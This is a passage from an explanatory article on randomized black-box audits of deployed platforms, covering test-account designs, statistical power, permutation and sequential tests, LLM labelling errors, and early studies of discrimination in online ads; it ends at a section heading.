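# Randomized black-box experiments for auditing deployed AI platforms

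## What is a randomized black-box audit?

A randomized black-box audit is an experiment that outsiders run on a deployed platform, meaning a service that uses an algorithm to choose or write its outputs, such as a social media feed, an advertising system, a search engine or a chatbot. The auditors cannot read the platform's code. They randomly vary one feature of the inputs they send it and compare the outputs. Economists developed the approach to detect discrimination by landlords and employers, and researchers have since applied it to algorithms.

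A recent audit of TikTok illustrates the idea and what it requires. In December 2025, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran pairs of accounts from German internet addresses. One account in each pair gave its user's age as 16 or 17, and the other as 20 or 21. The two accounts had the same gender, interest and hours online. For a day, a program searched for videos on the pair's topic and watched, liked and bookmarked them. Then, for ten days, both accounts scrolled for an hour at the same time, engaging with anything on topic and skipping the rest. In the fitness pair, the adult account received 301 formal advertisements, the kind that someone pays TikTok to distribute, and the younger account received none. In the gaming pair, the adult account received 208 and the younger account 7.

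Age could explain the difference, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to show minors advertising based on profiling, which gives TikTok good reason to treat the two accounts differently. But the third pair, interested in beauty, showed the opposite pattern, with 6 formal ads for the adult and 21 for the minor. The three adult accounts ranged from 6 to 301 formal ads, a spread almost as wide as the largest gap between an adult and a minor. Interest may explain some of that spread, and so may chance. A feed reacts to what an account has just watched, so a small difference on the first morning can grow over ten days. With only one adult and one minor account in each pair, the effect of age can't be separated from the effect of anything else peculiar to each account. Hundreds of ads don't solve this problem, because they all came through the same few accounts.

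Auditors can attribute a difference to age if they repeat the comparison and assign the ages at random. They create many pairs of accounts and toss a coin for each pair to decide which account gets the earlier birth date. Any other trait that differs between the two accounts then belongs to the older one about as often as to the younger one. If age made no difference, the "adult" account would still come out ahead in a single pair half the time, but it would come out ahead in all of ten pairs only about once in a thousand attempts.

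### Why ordinary user data cannot settle the matter

Most outside auditors have only black-box access: they can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs, but cannot see its code, internal data or the numerical weights of a trained model. To learn how a platform treats different kinds of user, they can run test accounts that pose as ordinary users, known in the research literature as sock puppets. They vary a signal, which is a trait that the platform can see or infer. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) varied three signals on the social network X: age through the birth date given at registration, gender through the display name, and location through the internet address. Only age was declared directly. An outsider cannot check whether X infers gender from a name, so a finding of "no effect of gender"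 may mean either that X treats men and women alike or that it did not infer the accounts' gender.

Comparing real users would be simpler. The trouble is that older and younger people also differ in what they click, whom they follow and when they log on, and a personalized feed responds to all of it. Write Y for the outcome (say, the share of political posts in a feed), s for the signal and π for the user's way of behaving. A comparison of two groups of real users changes both s and π. Adding and subtracting one term splits the difference in two:

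E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] = (E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first bracket is the platform's response to the signal with behaviour held fixed. The second is its response to behaviour with the signal held fixed. User data can only be used to estimate their sum, however large the sample. Adjusting for what people clicked does not separate the two, because clicks depend partly on what the platform had already recommended. Observational studies are still useful as a record of what people see. For example, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examines the visibility of accounts on Twitter before it became X, is presented as a description of user experience rather than a strict causal assessment.

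Morosini and colleagues used GPT-4o to hold behaviour fixed. They wrote 14 personas, each with a set age, gender, home, education and political outlook, and the model decided how each persona would react to every post. Each persona ran 80 accounts, randomly assigned to four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own profile, and the others displayed a different location, age or gender while the instructions to the model stayed the same. The 1,120 accounts browsed X for 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Averaged over all personas, changing a profile signal mostly made no detectable difference. For individual personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and their directions varied. This result is much less striking than 301 ads against none, but the evidence for it is stronger.

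### From hired testers to posted résumés

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the logic of these audits to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to measure racial discrimination in housing. In the classic form, called a paired test, two people who match in everything except the trait under study approach the same landlord or apply for the same job, and the researchers record how each of them fares.

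People are hard to match, though. Researchers paired testers by height, age, dialect and dress and trained them for days, but critics still doubted that an employer would find the two testers in a pair equivalent. The testers also knew what the study was for and did not need the job, so their expectations could affect how they behaved in the interview. Because testers cost money, studies used few pairs, and one badly matched pair could account for a study's result.

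Written applications avoid most of this, and researchers in Britain were using them by 1970. In the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) took real résumés from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago applications and vice versa. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to each newspaper advertisement, randomly assigning a distinctively African-American name to one résumé of each quality and a distinctively White name to the other. In all, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 advertisements. Applicants with White names received about one callback per 10 résumés, compared with about one per 15 for applicants with African-American names. By the study's estimate, a White name increased callbacks as much as eight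 additional years of experience did.

Since the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, nothing else on the page can explain the gap. But this doesn't establish what the names conveyed to employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but don't sound that way to many people. They also checked whether employers might be reacting to social class, using the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little sign of it. Strictly, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. The same caution applies to platforms, where an auditor randomizes a birth date or a display name, not a person's actual age or gender.

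Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to algorithms. They noted that a housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, while an algorithm audit usually targets one company. This makes an algorithm audit more like investigative reporting and more likely to meet organized resistance. It also inherits the ethical problems of audit studies, which deceive their subjects, do without informed consent and waste the time of people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers have accepted these problems because the evidence matters to the public, a justification that covers only important questions.

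### Five designs, two of them experiments

The same paper set out five ways to audit an algorithm, and its scheme still organizes the field.

| Design | What the auditors do | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's source code | No |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect it with their agreement | No |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated automated queries and record the results | Not as originally defined |
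| Sock puppet audit | Run test accounts by computer program | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as testers | Yes, for whatever the testers can vary |

An alternative to running experiments is to read the platform's code. There is a precedent for requiring disclosure. American Airlines used its SABRE booking system to favour its own flights in the listings that travel agents saw, and in 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code alone would reveal much, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it runs on. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) supports that doubt. Working backwards from the X timeline through a public release of roughly 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer reached 13 dead ends, where live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that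 X left out. For example, the code gives a default value of 0.75 to the factor that lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, but X may override that value in production. Black-box methods have a different limit, which Bekavac and Mayer also point out: they can establish that a system behaves in a certain way but not why.

A noninvasive user audit does not disturb the platform, but it runs into the problem of mixed causes described above. Scraping suits public information. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* queried Netflix page by page and found 76,897 film micro-genres. In the original scheme, scraping involves no manipulation, but it can also be an experiment, as when an auditor sends a chatbot the same question under randomly drawn names.

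Sock puppet and crowdsourced audits differ only in whether the tester is a program or a person. An auditor can randomly assign which search a recruited person runs or which profile they adopt, but not their age or the history of an existing account, so test accounts are better for studying those traits. Sandvig and colleagues still preferred crowdsourcing, mainly because they expected American computer-crime law to make test accounts unworkable in most important cases.

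### What auditors have looked for

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits and sorted them by the problem each investigated. Twenty-one examined discrimination, in which an algorithm treats or affects people differently depending on their race, age, gender, location or class. Twenty-nine examined distortion, in which an algorithm presents media in a way that obscures an underlying reality, for instance by favouring one political side or spreading misleading information. Five examined exploitation, such as inferring sensitive facts about people without their consent or using others' content without credit. Seven examined misjudgement, in which an algorithm makes incorrect predictions or classifications.

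The field has since grown and focused more on distortion. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a review later extended to the end of 2024, covers 176 studies. An earlier version, *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), counts 128 of them by problem: 86 on distortion, 31 on discrimination, 6 on misjudgement and 5 on exploitation. Distortion thus rose from just under half of Bandy's sample to two-thirds. Part of that increase arises because the newer review leaves out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as police facial recognition.

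Researchers still use test accounts, despite the expectation that the law would stop them. Urman and colleagues count 48 studies that modelled particular users, usually with test accounts, and 32 that used crowdsourcing. Another 10 repurposed a platform's own functions, all to study ad delivery. The most common method, used in 87 studies, was scraping without modelling a user, so much of what is called algorithm auditing assigns no user traits, randomly or otherwise. Coverage is also uneven. Google Search appears in 67 studies and TikTok in 5; 100 studies include data from the United States, and none examines content in Hindi. Audits of generative AI first appeared in 2023 and numbered 13 by the end of 2024, probably an undercount because many tests of chatbots are not called audits.

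### Statutory audits and platforms' own experiments

A statutory audit resembles a randomized black-box audit, but it is a compliance review that a company must commission by law, such as the yearly audit of very large platforms under the DSA. Solarova and colleagues report that the published reports rely mostly on methods from financial auditing and IT controls, which suit static systems better than feeds that adapt to each user. They want the yearly review to include tests of a platform's behaviour, such as their own comparison of paired accounts.

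Platforms also experiment on their own users. Twitter compared people it had assigned to an algorithmic feed with people assigned to a chronological one, and Meta has varied its users' exposure to algorithmic curation. LinkedIn tested a new ranking for its recruiter search that, by Bandy's account, gave gender-representative results for 95% of queries, against 50% for the old one, and then adopted it worldwide. Morosini and colleagues regard such experiments as the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but say they are rare and depend on the company's willingness. Because a platform can randomize the algorithm, it can measure how a change of algorithm affects real people. An outsider can't change the algorithm, so they randomize the apparent user instead and measure how the deployed algorithm responds to who someone seems to be.

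## How is the experiment designed and analysed?

In a hypothetical example, an auditor wants to know whether a social media platform shows more political posts to users who give their age as 55 than to users who give it as 25. The auditor creates 40 accounts, randomly assigns 20 to display the older age and 20 the younger, and records 200 posts from each account's feed. About 20% of the posts are political. Whether the auditor can answer the question with these 8,000 posts depends mostly on decisions they make before the first account logs on.

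### Choosing the quantity to measure

The estimand is the exact quantity that an experiment sets out to measure. In the invented audit it is the average effect of the displayed age:

E[Y | signal 1] − E[Y | signal 0], with behaviour held fixed

Y is the share of political posts among the 200 that an account receives. Signal 1 is the older age and signal 0 the younger one. E is the average over all the feeds the platform might have produced for such an account.

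Auditors can hold behaviour fixed in two ways. Morosini and colleagues fix the rule by which an account reacts to posts, so its actions depend on what its feed shows. If the rule is to like political posts and the platform shows the "55-year-old" a few extra ones on the first day, that account will like more of them and its feed will drift further from the others. The estimand then includes this drift, which is appropriate if the question is what happens to real users with those habits. An auditor who wants only the platform's direct response to age can instead have every account perform identical actions on a schedule, whatever the feed contains. The two estimands can differ substantially, so two correct audits of the same platform may report different results.

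An estimand also applies only to a particular time and kind of account. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat two earlier test-account studies, but met so many obstacles that it had to adjust their design. It concluded that such findings stay valid only for a short time. Including more kinds of account makes the answer more general but the audit more complex. According to *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), a more complex audit is more precise and more valid, but takes more testers, time and money. If the invented audit also varied gender and location, with two values each, the average effect of age would still be estimated from all 40 accounts, but any finding about older women in cities would rest on only five.

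### Choosing the unit

The unit of an experiment is whatever receives its own random assignment. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), which applied the logic of randomized trials to web tracking, considered several possible units for a study of Google's ads. Treating Google as the unit gives a sample of one, and treating every ad as a unit gives a large sample but little information about how Google tracks people. The study instead used the browser instance, with its own cookies and history, as a stand-in for a person. In the invented audit, the unit is the account because the auditor assigned ages to accounts, not posts.

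This matters because posts from the same account are usually more alike than posts from different accounts. The 2014 study had two browsers reload a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times, a minute apart, and plotted the ads that Google served. Each browser seemed to receive certain kinds of ad for a while and then switch to other kinds.

Write ρ for the correlation between two posts from one account and m for the number of posts per account. The variance of an account's total is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent posts, the variance therefore grows by a factor known as the design effect:

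1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that ρ is only 0.01 in the invented audit. With 200 posts per account, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99, so the 4,000 posts in each arm provide about as much information as 1,340 independent ones. The standard deviation of an account's political share is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2.99 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the posts were independent. An auditor who tested the posts as if they were independent would find a statistically significant difference at the 5% level in about a quarter of audits where age had no effect.

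For a chatbot without memory of past conversations, a fresh conversation can serve as the unit. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, however, which creates a similar problem. Asking one question a thousand times gives a precise result for that question but shows very little about how the chatbot handles the topic.

### Measuring the noise floor and choosing the sample size

Two identical accounts rarely see identical feeds, so auditors run twin accounts to measure the noise floor, which is how much results differ when nothing has been varied. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) created a twin for each control account on Amazon, had it perform the same tasks, and attributed a difference in search results to personalization only if it exceeded the difference between twins. The 2025 TikTok study ran two identical accounts at the same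 time in one of its scenarios.

In the invented audit, two accounts with the same displayed age would differ by 5.5 points on average, so a six-point gap between one older and one younger account could easily be noise. Two pairs of twins, as in the Amazon audit, show that noise exists but give only a rough idea of its size.

How auditors should use the noise floor depends on the outcome they measure. When they compare the average share of political posts in two randomized groups, noise pushes the difference up as often as down, so it makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. But when they measure overlap and two accounts share 70% of their search results, noise may explain all of the remaining 30%, and running more accounts won't remove it. They therefore have to compare the overlap between arms with the overlap between twins.

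The auditor can also use twins to estimate σ, the standard deviation between accounts, which is needed to choose a sample size. With n accounts in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For the audit to have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The smallest difference that the audit can reliably detect is therefore about 2.8σ√(2/n).

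| Design of the invented audit | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 20 accounts per arm, 200 posts each | 4.3 points |
| The same, wrongly treating posts as independent | 2.5 points |
| 20 accounts per arm, 400 posts each | 4.0 points |
| 40 accounts per arm, 200 posts each | 3.1 points |
| 100 accounts per arm, 200 posts each | 1.9 points |

Doubling the number of accounts helps far more than doubling the number of posts. With 20 accounts per arm, no number of posts would bring the limit below 3.5 points. The limit also depends heavily on ρ, which auditors seldom know in advance. If ρ is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the limit rises from 4.3 points to 8.3. A null result from an audit of this size does not show that the platform ignores age, because the audit may have missed an effect of three or four points. The auditor should therefore publish the range of effects consistent with the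 data.

When the outcome doesn't fit the formula, auditors can estimate power by simulating the study many times and counting how often it detects an effect of a given size. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, simulated 200 studies per design, pooling eight prompts and three models. It treats the resulting power as an upper bound, because an auditor who tests one prompt on one model has far less data.

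### Running the arms side by side

Random assignment makes the two groups of accounts comparable at the start, but the auditor still has to avoid treating them differently afterwards. If the older accounts browse in the morning and the younger ones in the evening, any difference between them may come from changes in the news during the day.

For this reason auditors run both arms at the same time. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) paired each crawler with one that used the alternative setting, and the two reached the same position in their recommendation chains within a few seconds of each other. They ran all crawlers from one location and directed them to YouTube servers in one region, since servers in different places may hold different versions of the index. YouTube may also be testing new features on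 some users at any moment, so they gathered at least eight identical, synchronized crawls for each setting to avoid mistaking such a test for an effect of the setting.

Earlier actions can affect the results of later ones. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), another audit of Amazon, left 20 minutes between searches because work on Google Search had found that one search affected the next if they were less than 11 minutes apart.

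Accounts can also influence one another, which statisticians call interference. The 2014 study tested for this with a browser that visited car websites and then collected Google ads from a news page. In a randomly chosen half of the rounds, seven other browsers ran alongside it. Over four repetitions, the browser collected 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads when it ran alone, and 25, 33, 47 and 52 when the others were running. The study did not identify the mechanism, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that test accounts on one machine are independent.

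A shared internet address is one likely channel, since a platform may take the accounts behind it for a household or a bot farm. Suppose the invented audit put all the older accounts behind one address and all the younger ones behind another. The auditor couldn't then separate the effect of age from the effect of the address, and the audit would in effect have one unit per arm. Giving each account its own address solves this. If addresses are scarce, the auditor can put one account of each age behind every address, so that both ages use the same addresses. The platform may then blend the two accounts' interests and shrink the difference between them. The auditor can avoid that by randomly assigning one age to all the accounts behind each address, but must then count addresses as the units.

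### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The auditor can make many comparisons with eight thousand posts. They could look at political posts, angry posts or posts from large accounts, in the first week or the last, among all accounts or only those that like sports. Even if age has no effect on anything, about one in 20 of these comparisons will be significant at the 5% level.

The usual protection is to write a plan before collecting any data and, ideally, to register it publicly. The plan names the main outcome, the comparison, the method for labelling posts and the audit's end date. It also states how to handle accounts that the platform bans during the audit.

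The same outcome can be calculated in more than one way. Morosini and colleagues wanted to know how much more of a given kind of content X's algorithm shows a user than a chronological feed would. For daily comparisons, they subtracted the chronological feed's share of that content from the algorithmic feed's share. They didn't divide the shares because an account often saw no toxic posts in its chronological feed on a given day, which makes the ratio undefined. Both methods are defensible, but an auditor who chooses between them after seeing both results can pick the more striking one.

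### Comparing the arms

The 2014 study proves that no analysis of inputs and outputs alone can establish with certainty that a system uses a given input, because a system that ignored the input could produce the same outputs by chance. Black-box evidence is therefore always statistical. The auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

The permutation test does this using only the random assignment. In a smaller version of the invented audit, with four accounts per arm, the older accounts see 27%, 26%, 24% and 23% political posts, and the younger ones 22%, 21%, 19% and 18%, so the averages differ by five points. If age has no effect, each account would have seen the same feed under either label. The random draw could have given the older label to any four of the eight accounts, which makes 70 possible assignments, and the auditor computes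 the difference between the averages for each. The one-sided p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if age has no effect. Only the actual assignment gives a difference as large as five points, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

With four accounts in each arm, there are 70 possible assignments, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/70. With 20 accounts per arm there are about 138 billion, so a computer draws several thousand at random instead of checking them all. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) presented AdFisher, a tool that used this permutation test on Google's ads.

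The test has to shuffle the labels in the same way the auditor originally assigned them. If the auditor tossed a coin within each pair of accounts, the test may only swap labels within pairs. Three pairs allow eight assignments, so even if Solarova and colleagues had randomized the ages in their three TikTok pairs, and all three pairs had differed in the same direction, the p-value could not have been below 1/8.

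The permutation test doesn't require the share of political posts to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. It also remains valid under interference, because if age has no effect on any feed, swapping the ages changes nothing, including how the accounts affect one another. But a small p-value shows only that age affected at least one feed. To measure the size of the effect, the auditor needs an estimate with a margin of error calculated across accounts. Interference matters for this estimate because the gap between accounts that influence each other may differ from the gap that two separate users would experience.

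#### Blocks and subgroups

Much of the variation between accounts comes from known sources, such as the interests the auditor gave them, and blocking removes this part of the variation. The auditor sorts accounts into groups with the same interests and randomizes within each group, so every kind of account appears equally often in both arms. Morosini and colleagues did this by randomizing separately within each persona. If interests accounted for half of the variance between accounts in the invented audit, blocking would lower the smallest detectable difference from 4.3 points to 3.1, as much as doubling the number of accounts would.

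Comparing blocks also shows whether an effect differs between kinds of user. A platform might show older sports fans five points more politics than younger ones, and older gamers five points less. Averaged over the two groups, the effect of age is zero. This may be why Morosini and colleagues found so little effect on average, even though a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the effects were zero for every persona.

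Detecting a difference in effects between groups takes far more data than detecting an average effect. If half of the invented accounts were sports fans and half gamers, the audit could reliably detect effects as small as 6.1 points within one group and differences as small as 8.7 points between the two groups' effects. Detecting a difference of 4.3 points would require four times as many accounts.

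#### Correcting for many tests

An audit with several signals, outcomes and subgroups produces many p-values, and some of them will be small by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false finding unlikely, but misses many real effects. Auditors more often use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of significant results that are false. For M tests and a limit of 5%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/M, and declares the first k results significant.

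Morosini and colleagues tested 18 average effects on X, and two had p-values below 0.05 (0.024 and 0.031). After correction for multiple testing, the thresholds for the two smallest p-values were 0.0028 and 0.0056, so neither effect remained significant. The correction works only if M, the number of tests, includes every test the auditor ran, even unpublished ones.

### Errors in the labels

Someone has to decide which of the 8,000 posts are political, and auditors now often leave that to a language model. Its mistakes distort the result in a predictable way. Let θ be the true share of political posts and p the share that the model labels as political. The model's sensitivity, q₁, is the proportion of political posts that it recognizes, and its specificity, q₀, is the proportion of other posts that it correctly leaves out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy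 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, start from a standard relationship:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Subtracting one arm from the other cancels the last term, so the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, that factor is 0.8, and a true difference of five points is measured as four. The overall share is still almost right, at 21% instead of 20%, because the missed posts and false alarms nearly cancel out, so an auditor who checks only that share will not notice the problem. In the invented audit, these errors raise the smallest true difference that the audit can detect from 4.3 to about 4.8 points.

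All this assumes that the model has the same error rates in both arms. Suppose older accounts see more posts about local history, which the model tends to mistake for politics, so that its specificity is 92% in that arm and 95% in the other. The audit would then find a difference of 2.4 points where there is none. Hiding each account's age from whoever labels the posts is sensible, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the posts themselves differ.

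The solution is to have people label a random sample of posts from each arm. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of using such a sample. The older one, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, estimates the model's sensitivity and specificity and solves the equation above for θ. The newer one, prediction-powered inference, takes the share that the model reports for all posts and subtracts the model's average error in the human-labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that the newer method is more precise in large samples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for this and related corrections.

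The hand-labelled sample has to be large because the estimate of sensitivity depends only on the political posts in it. Morosini and colleagues checked their classifier against 200 labelled posts. In the invented audit, 200 random posts would include about 40 political ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often faulty labels lead to wrong conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, and missed effects were more common than false ones. Newer models label more accurately, but that may not help much, because accuracy explained only 8% of the variation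 in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Errors were most frequent where the p-value was close to 0.05, as it often is in audits that look for small effects.

They also showed that a researcher could easily cheat by choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt, which could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. They therefore advise researchers to register the model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they tried. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to about 10%. The statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the share of real effects missed, in some cases by as much as 60 percentage points.

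Having several models vote on a label is a weaker safeguard than the number of models suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) relates this to the design effect, which it traces to Kish (1965). A large panel of models may amount to only a few independent votes, just as 200 posts from one account are worth fewer than 200 independent posts. The paper also points out that disagreement between people about a label is not always a mistake. For a category as loose as "political", the auditor may have to report how the result changes with the definition.

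### Stopping early

Accounts and human labels cost money, so an auditor wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values aren't reliable when used this way. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and one who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get one eventually, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

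*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) replaces the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler who doubts that a system is fair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new result before seeing it. If the system treats both groups alike, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to get richer. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the auditor can check after every bet and declare a difference once the wealth reaches 20.

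Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, extend the method to several groups at once. In each group, the wealth W changes as follows:

new W = old W × (1 + λZ)

Z is the latest observation, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with an average of zero if the system behaves as intended. The stake λ may depend only on what was observed before Z.

To use this in the invented audit, the auditor could run accounts in pairs, tossing a coin to decide which account in each pair is given the older age. Z is 1 if the older account sees more political posts and −1 if it sees fewer, and the stake stays at 0.5. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, so the audit can stop after eight pairs. If the true difference is 4.3 points, the older account sees more political posts in about 73% of pairs, and the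 auditor needs just under 30 pairs on average, which is more than the 20 accounts per arm of the original design. If the true difference is twice as large, about 11 pairs are enough. The method therefore saves the most accounts when the effect is larger than the auditor expected, and only if the pairs run one after another or in small batches.

Betting on single posts would produce more bets, but it would again wrongly treat posts as independent. Bharti and colleagues assume that observations within each group are independent, and posts from one account are not.

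An auditor testing several groups, such as different personas, has a separate wealth for each and must combine them. With the Bonferroni approach, the auditor checks only the largest wealth and raises the threshold from 1/α to k/α for k groups. Multiplying the wealths works much faster when most groups show an effect, but can fail when few do, because the groups without an effect lower the product. Averaging them is safer when effects are rare. Bharti and colleagues recommend a half-and-half mixture of the average and the product, which they prove does almost as well as the better method in either case. In simulations with 250 groups, the mixture reached the threshold within about 50 steps when three quarters of the groups deviated. When very few did, it was about as fast as the average, while the product alone had not reached the threshold after 1,000 steps. Because the bets can go in a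 different direction in each group, effects with opposite signs add to the evidence instead of cancelling out.

Small differences are hard to detect even with a sequential test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to check whether gateways, which pass customers' queries on to a language model, had secretly substituted a different one. With 30% of queries diverted, the test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a distinct model. When only a setting that controls the randomness of answers differed, the test detected the change in fewer than 1% of runs of 200 queries.

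Regulators face a similar limit if the law tolerates small disparities. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether the gap between two groups exceeds a permitted margin. This is closer to a legal question than whether the gap is exactly zero. When the true gap was close to the margin, the audits often ran out of queries without a verdict. The paper's stopping rule also lacks the exact guarantee of the betting tests.

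An auditor who uses earlier results to choose new cases also needs to ask a different question. Zhou and colleagues let the auditor focus on whichever group of inputs the system seems to handle worst, and they sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because the auditor deliberately looks for failures, those observations can show that the system fails for some sizeable group of inputs, but not how well it performs on average.

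Early stopping can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model label every item and send people mainly the items whose human verdict is hard to predict. Every item has some chance of a human check, and checked items that were less likely to be selected get more weight, so the selection doesn't bias the result. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, they reached their target precision with about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

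## Do advertising, job and housing platforms treat groups differently?

In the résumé experiments, employers chose whom to call back, but online an algorithm first chooses who sees the job ad. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and auditors have been testing ad systems for such discrimination since the early 2010s.

### Early tests of Google's ads

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined the ads that appear when someone searches for a person's name. In the autumn of 2012, Sweeney searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also placed ads. Their first names were ones that American parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to White babies. The most frequent advertiser was Instant Checkmate, which sold public records. Some of its ads were neutral, and others hinted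 that the person had an arrest record, whether or not the company's database contained one.

On Reuters, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for Black-identified names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 for White-identified names (48%). On Google, 92% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identified names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for White-identified names. The two groups differed more in how often the ads appeared on Google, which was 366 times for 835 Black-identified names and 66 times for 1,349 White-identified names.

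These differences are too large to dismiss, but Sweeney did not assign anything at random, and the names may differ in more than race. The ads' wording also varied from one first name to another. Dustin, a mostly White name, drew "arrest" ads 38 times out of 47, and Imani, a mostly Black name, drew them 2 times out of 8. If the wording depended on the first name, the 1,126 ads on Reuters amounted to far fewer independent observations than Sweeney assumed in her significance test.

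Sweeney did not determine the cause. Instant Checkmate may have written different ads for different names, although it said it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Or users may have clicked on "arrest" ads more often when the name sounded Black. Google's system first showed an advertiser's alternative texts equally often and then favoured those that attracted more clicks, so it could have reproduced users' prejudice in the ads it showed.

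*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* added random assignment. In May 2014, its AdFisher tool ran 1,000 simulated browsers in blocks of ten, setting half to "male" and half to "female" on the page where Google let users edit their advertising profile. All the browsers visited 100 popular employment websites and then collected Google's ads from the *Times of India* website. Two ads for a coaching service promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. They appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 male browsers and 60 female ones, so the gap does not come from a few unusual browsers.

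The p-value was below 0.00005 even after correction for multiple tests, but the effect was not stable. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the two ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male browsers, but they were too few for a significant result.

The experiment also could not establish who was responsible, because the ads shown to a test account reflect the combined decisions of Google and its advertisers. Google let advertisers target by gender, so the coaching company may have chosen to target men. Google's algorithm may also have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the company for ad space shown to women.

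In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) used test accounts to audit housing sites. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), programs imitated the behaviour of users of a particular race or gender, and the auditors compared the housing ads and search rankings that each profile received. They found differences by race in the ads and by gender in the recommended properties. However, a profile built through browsing indicates race or gender less precisely than a declared setting. Websites that appeal mainly to one group also cover particular subjects, and an ad system may respond to the subject instead of the group.

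On job sites, auditors have mostly compared existing candidates. Bandy cites an audit of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder in which men ranked above women with equivalent features. Another audit Bandy cites found evidence of race and gender discrimination in search results on the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr. Such comparisons can adjust only for features the auditors can see.

### Becoming the advertiser

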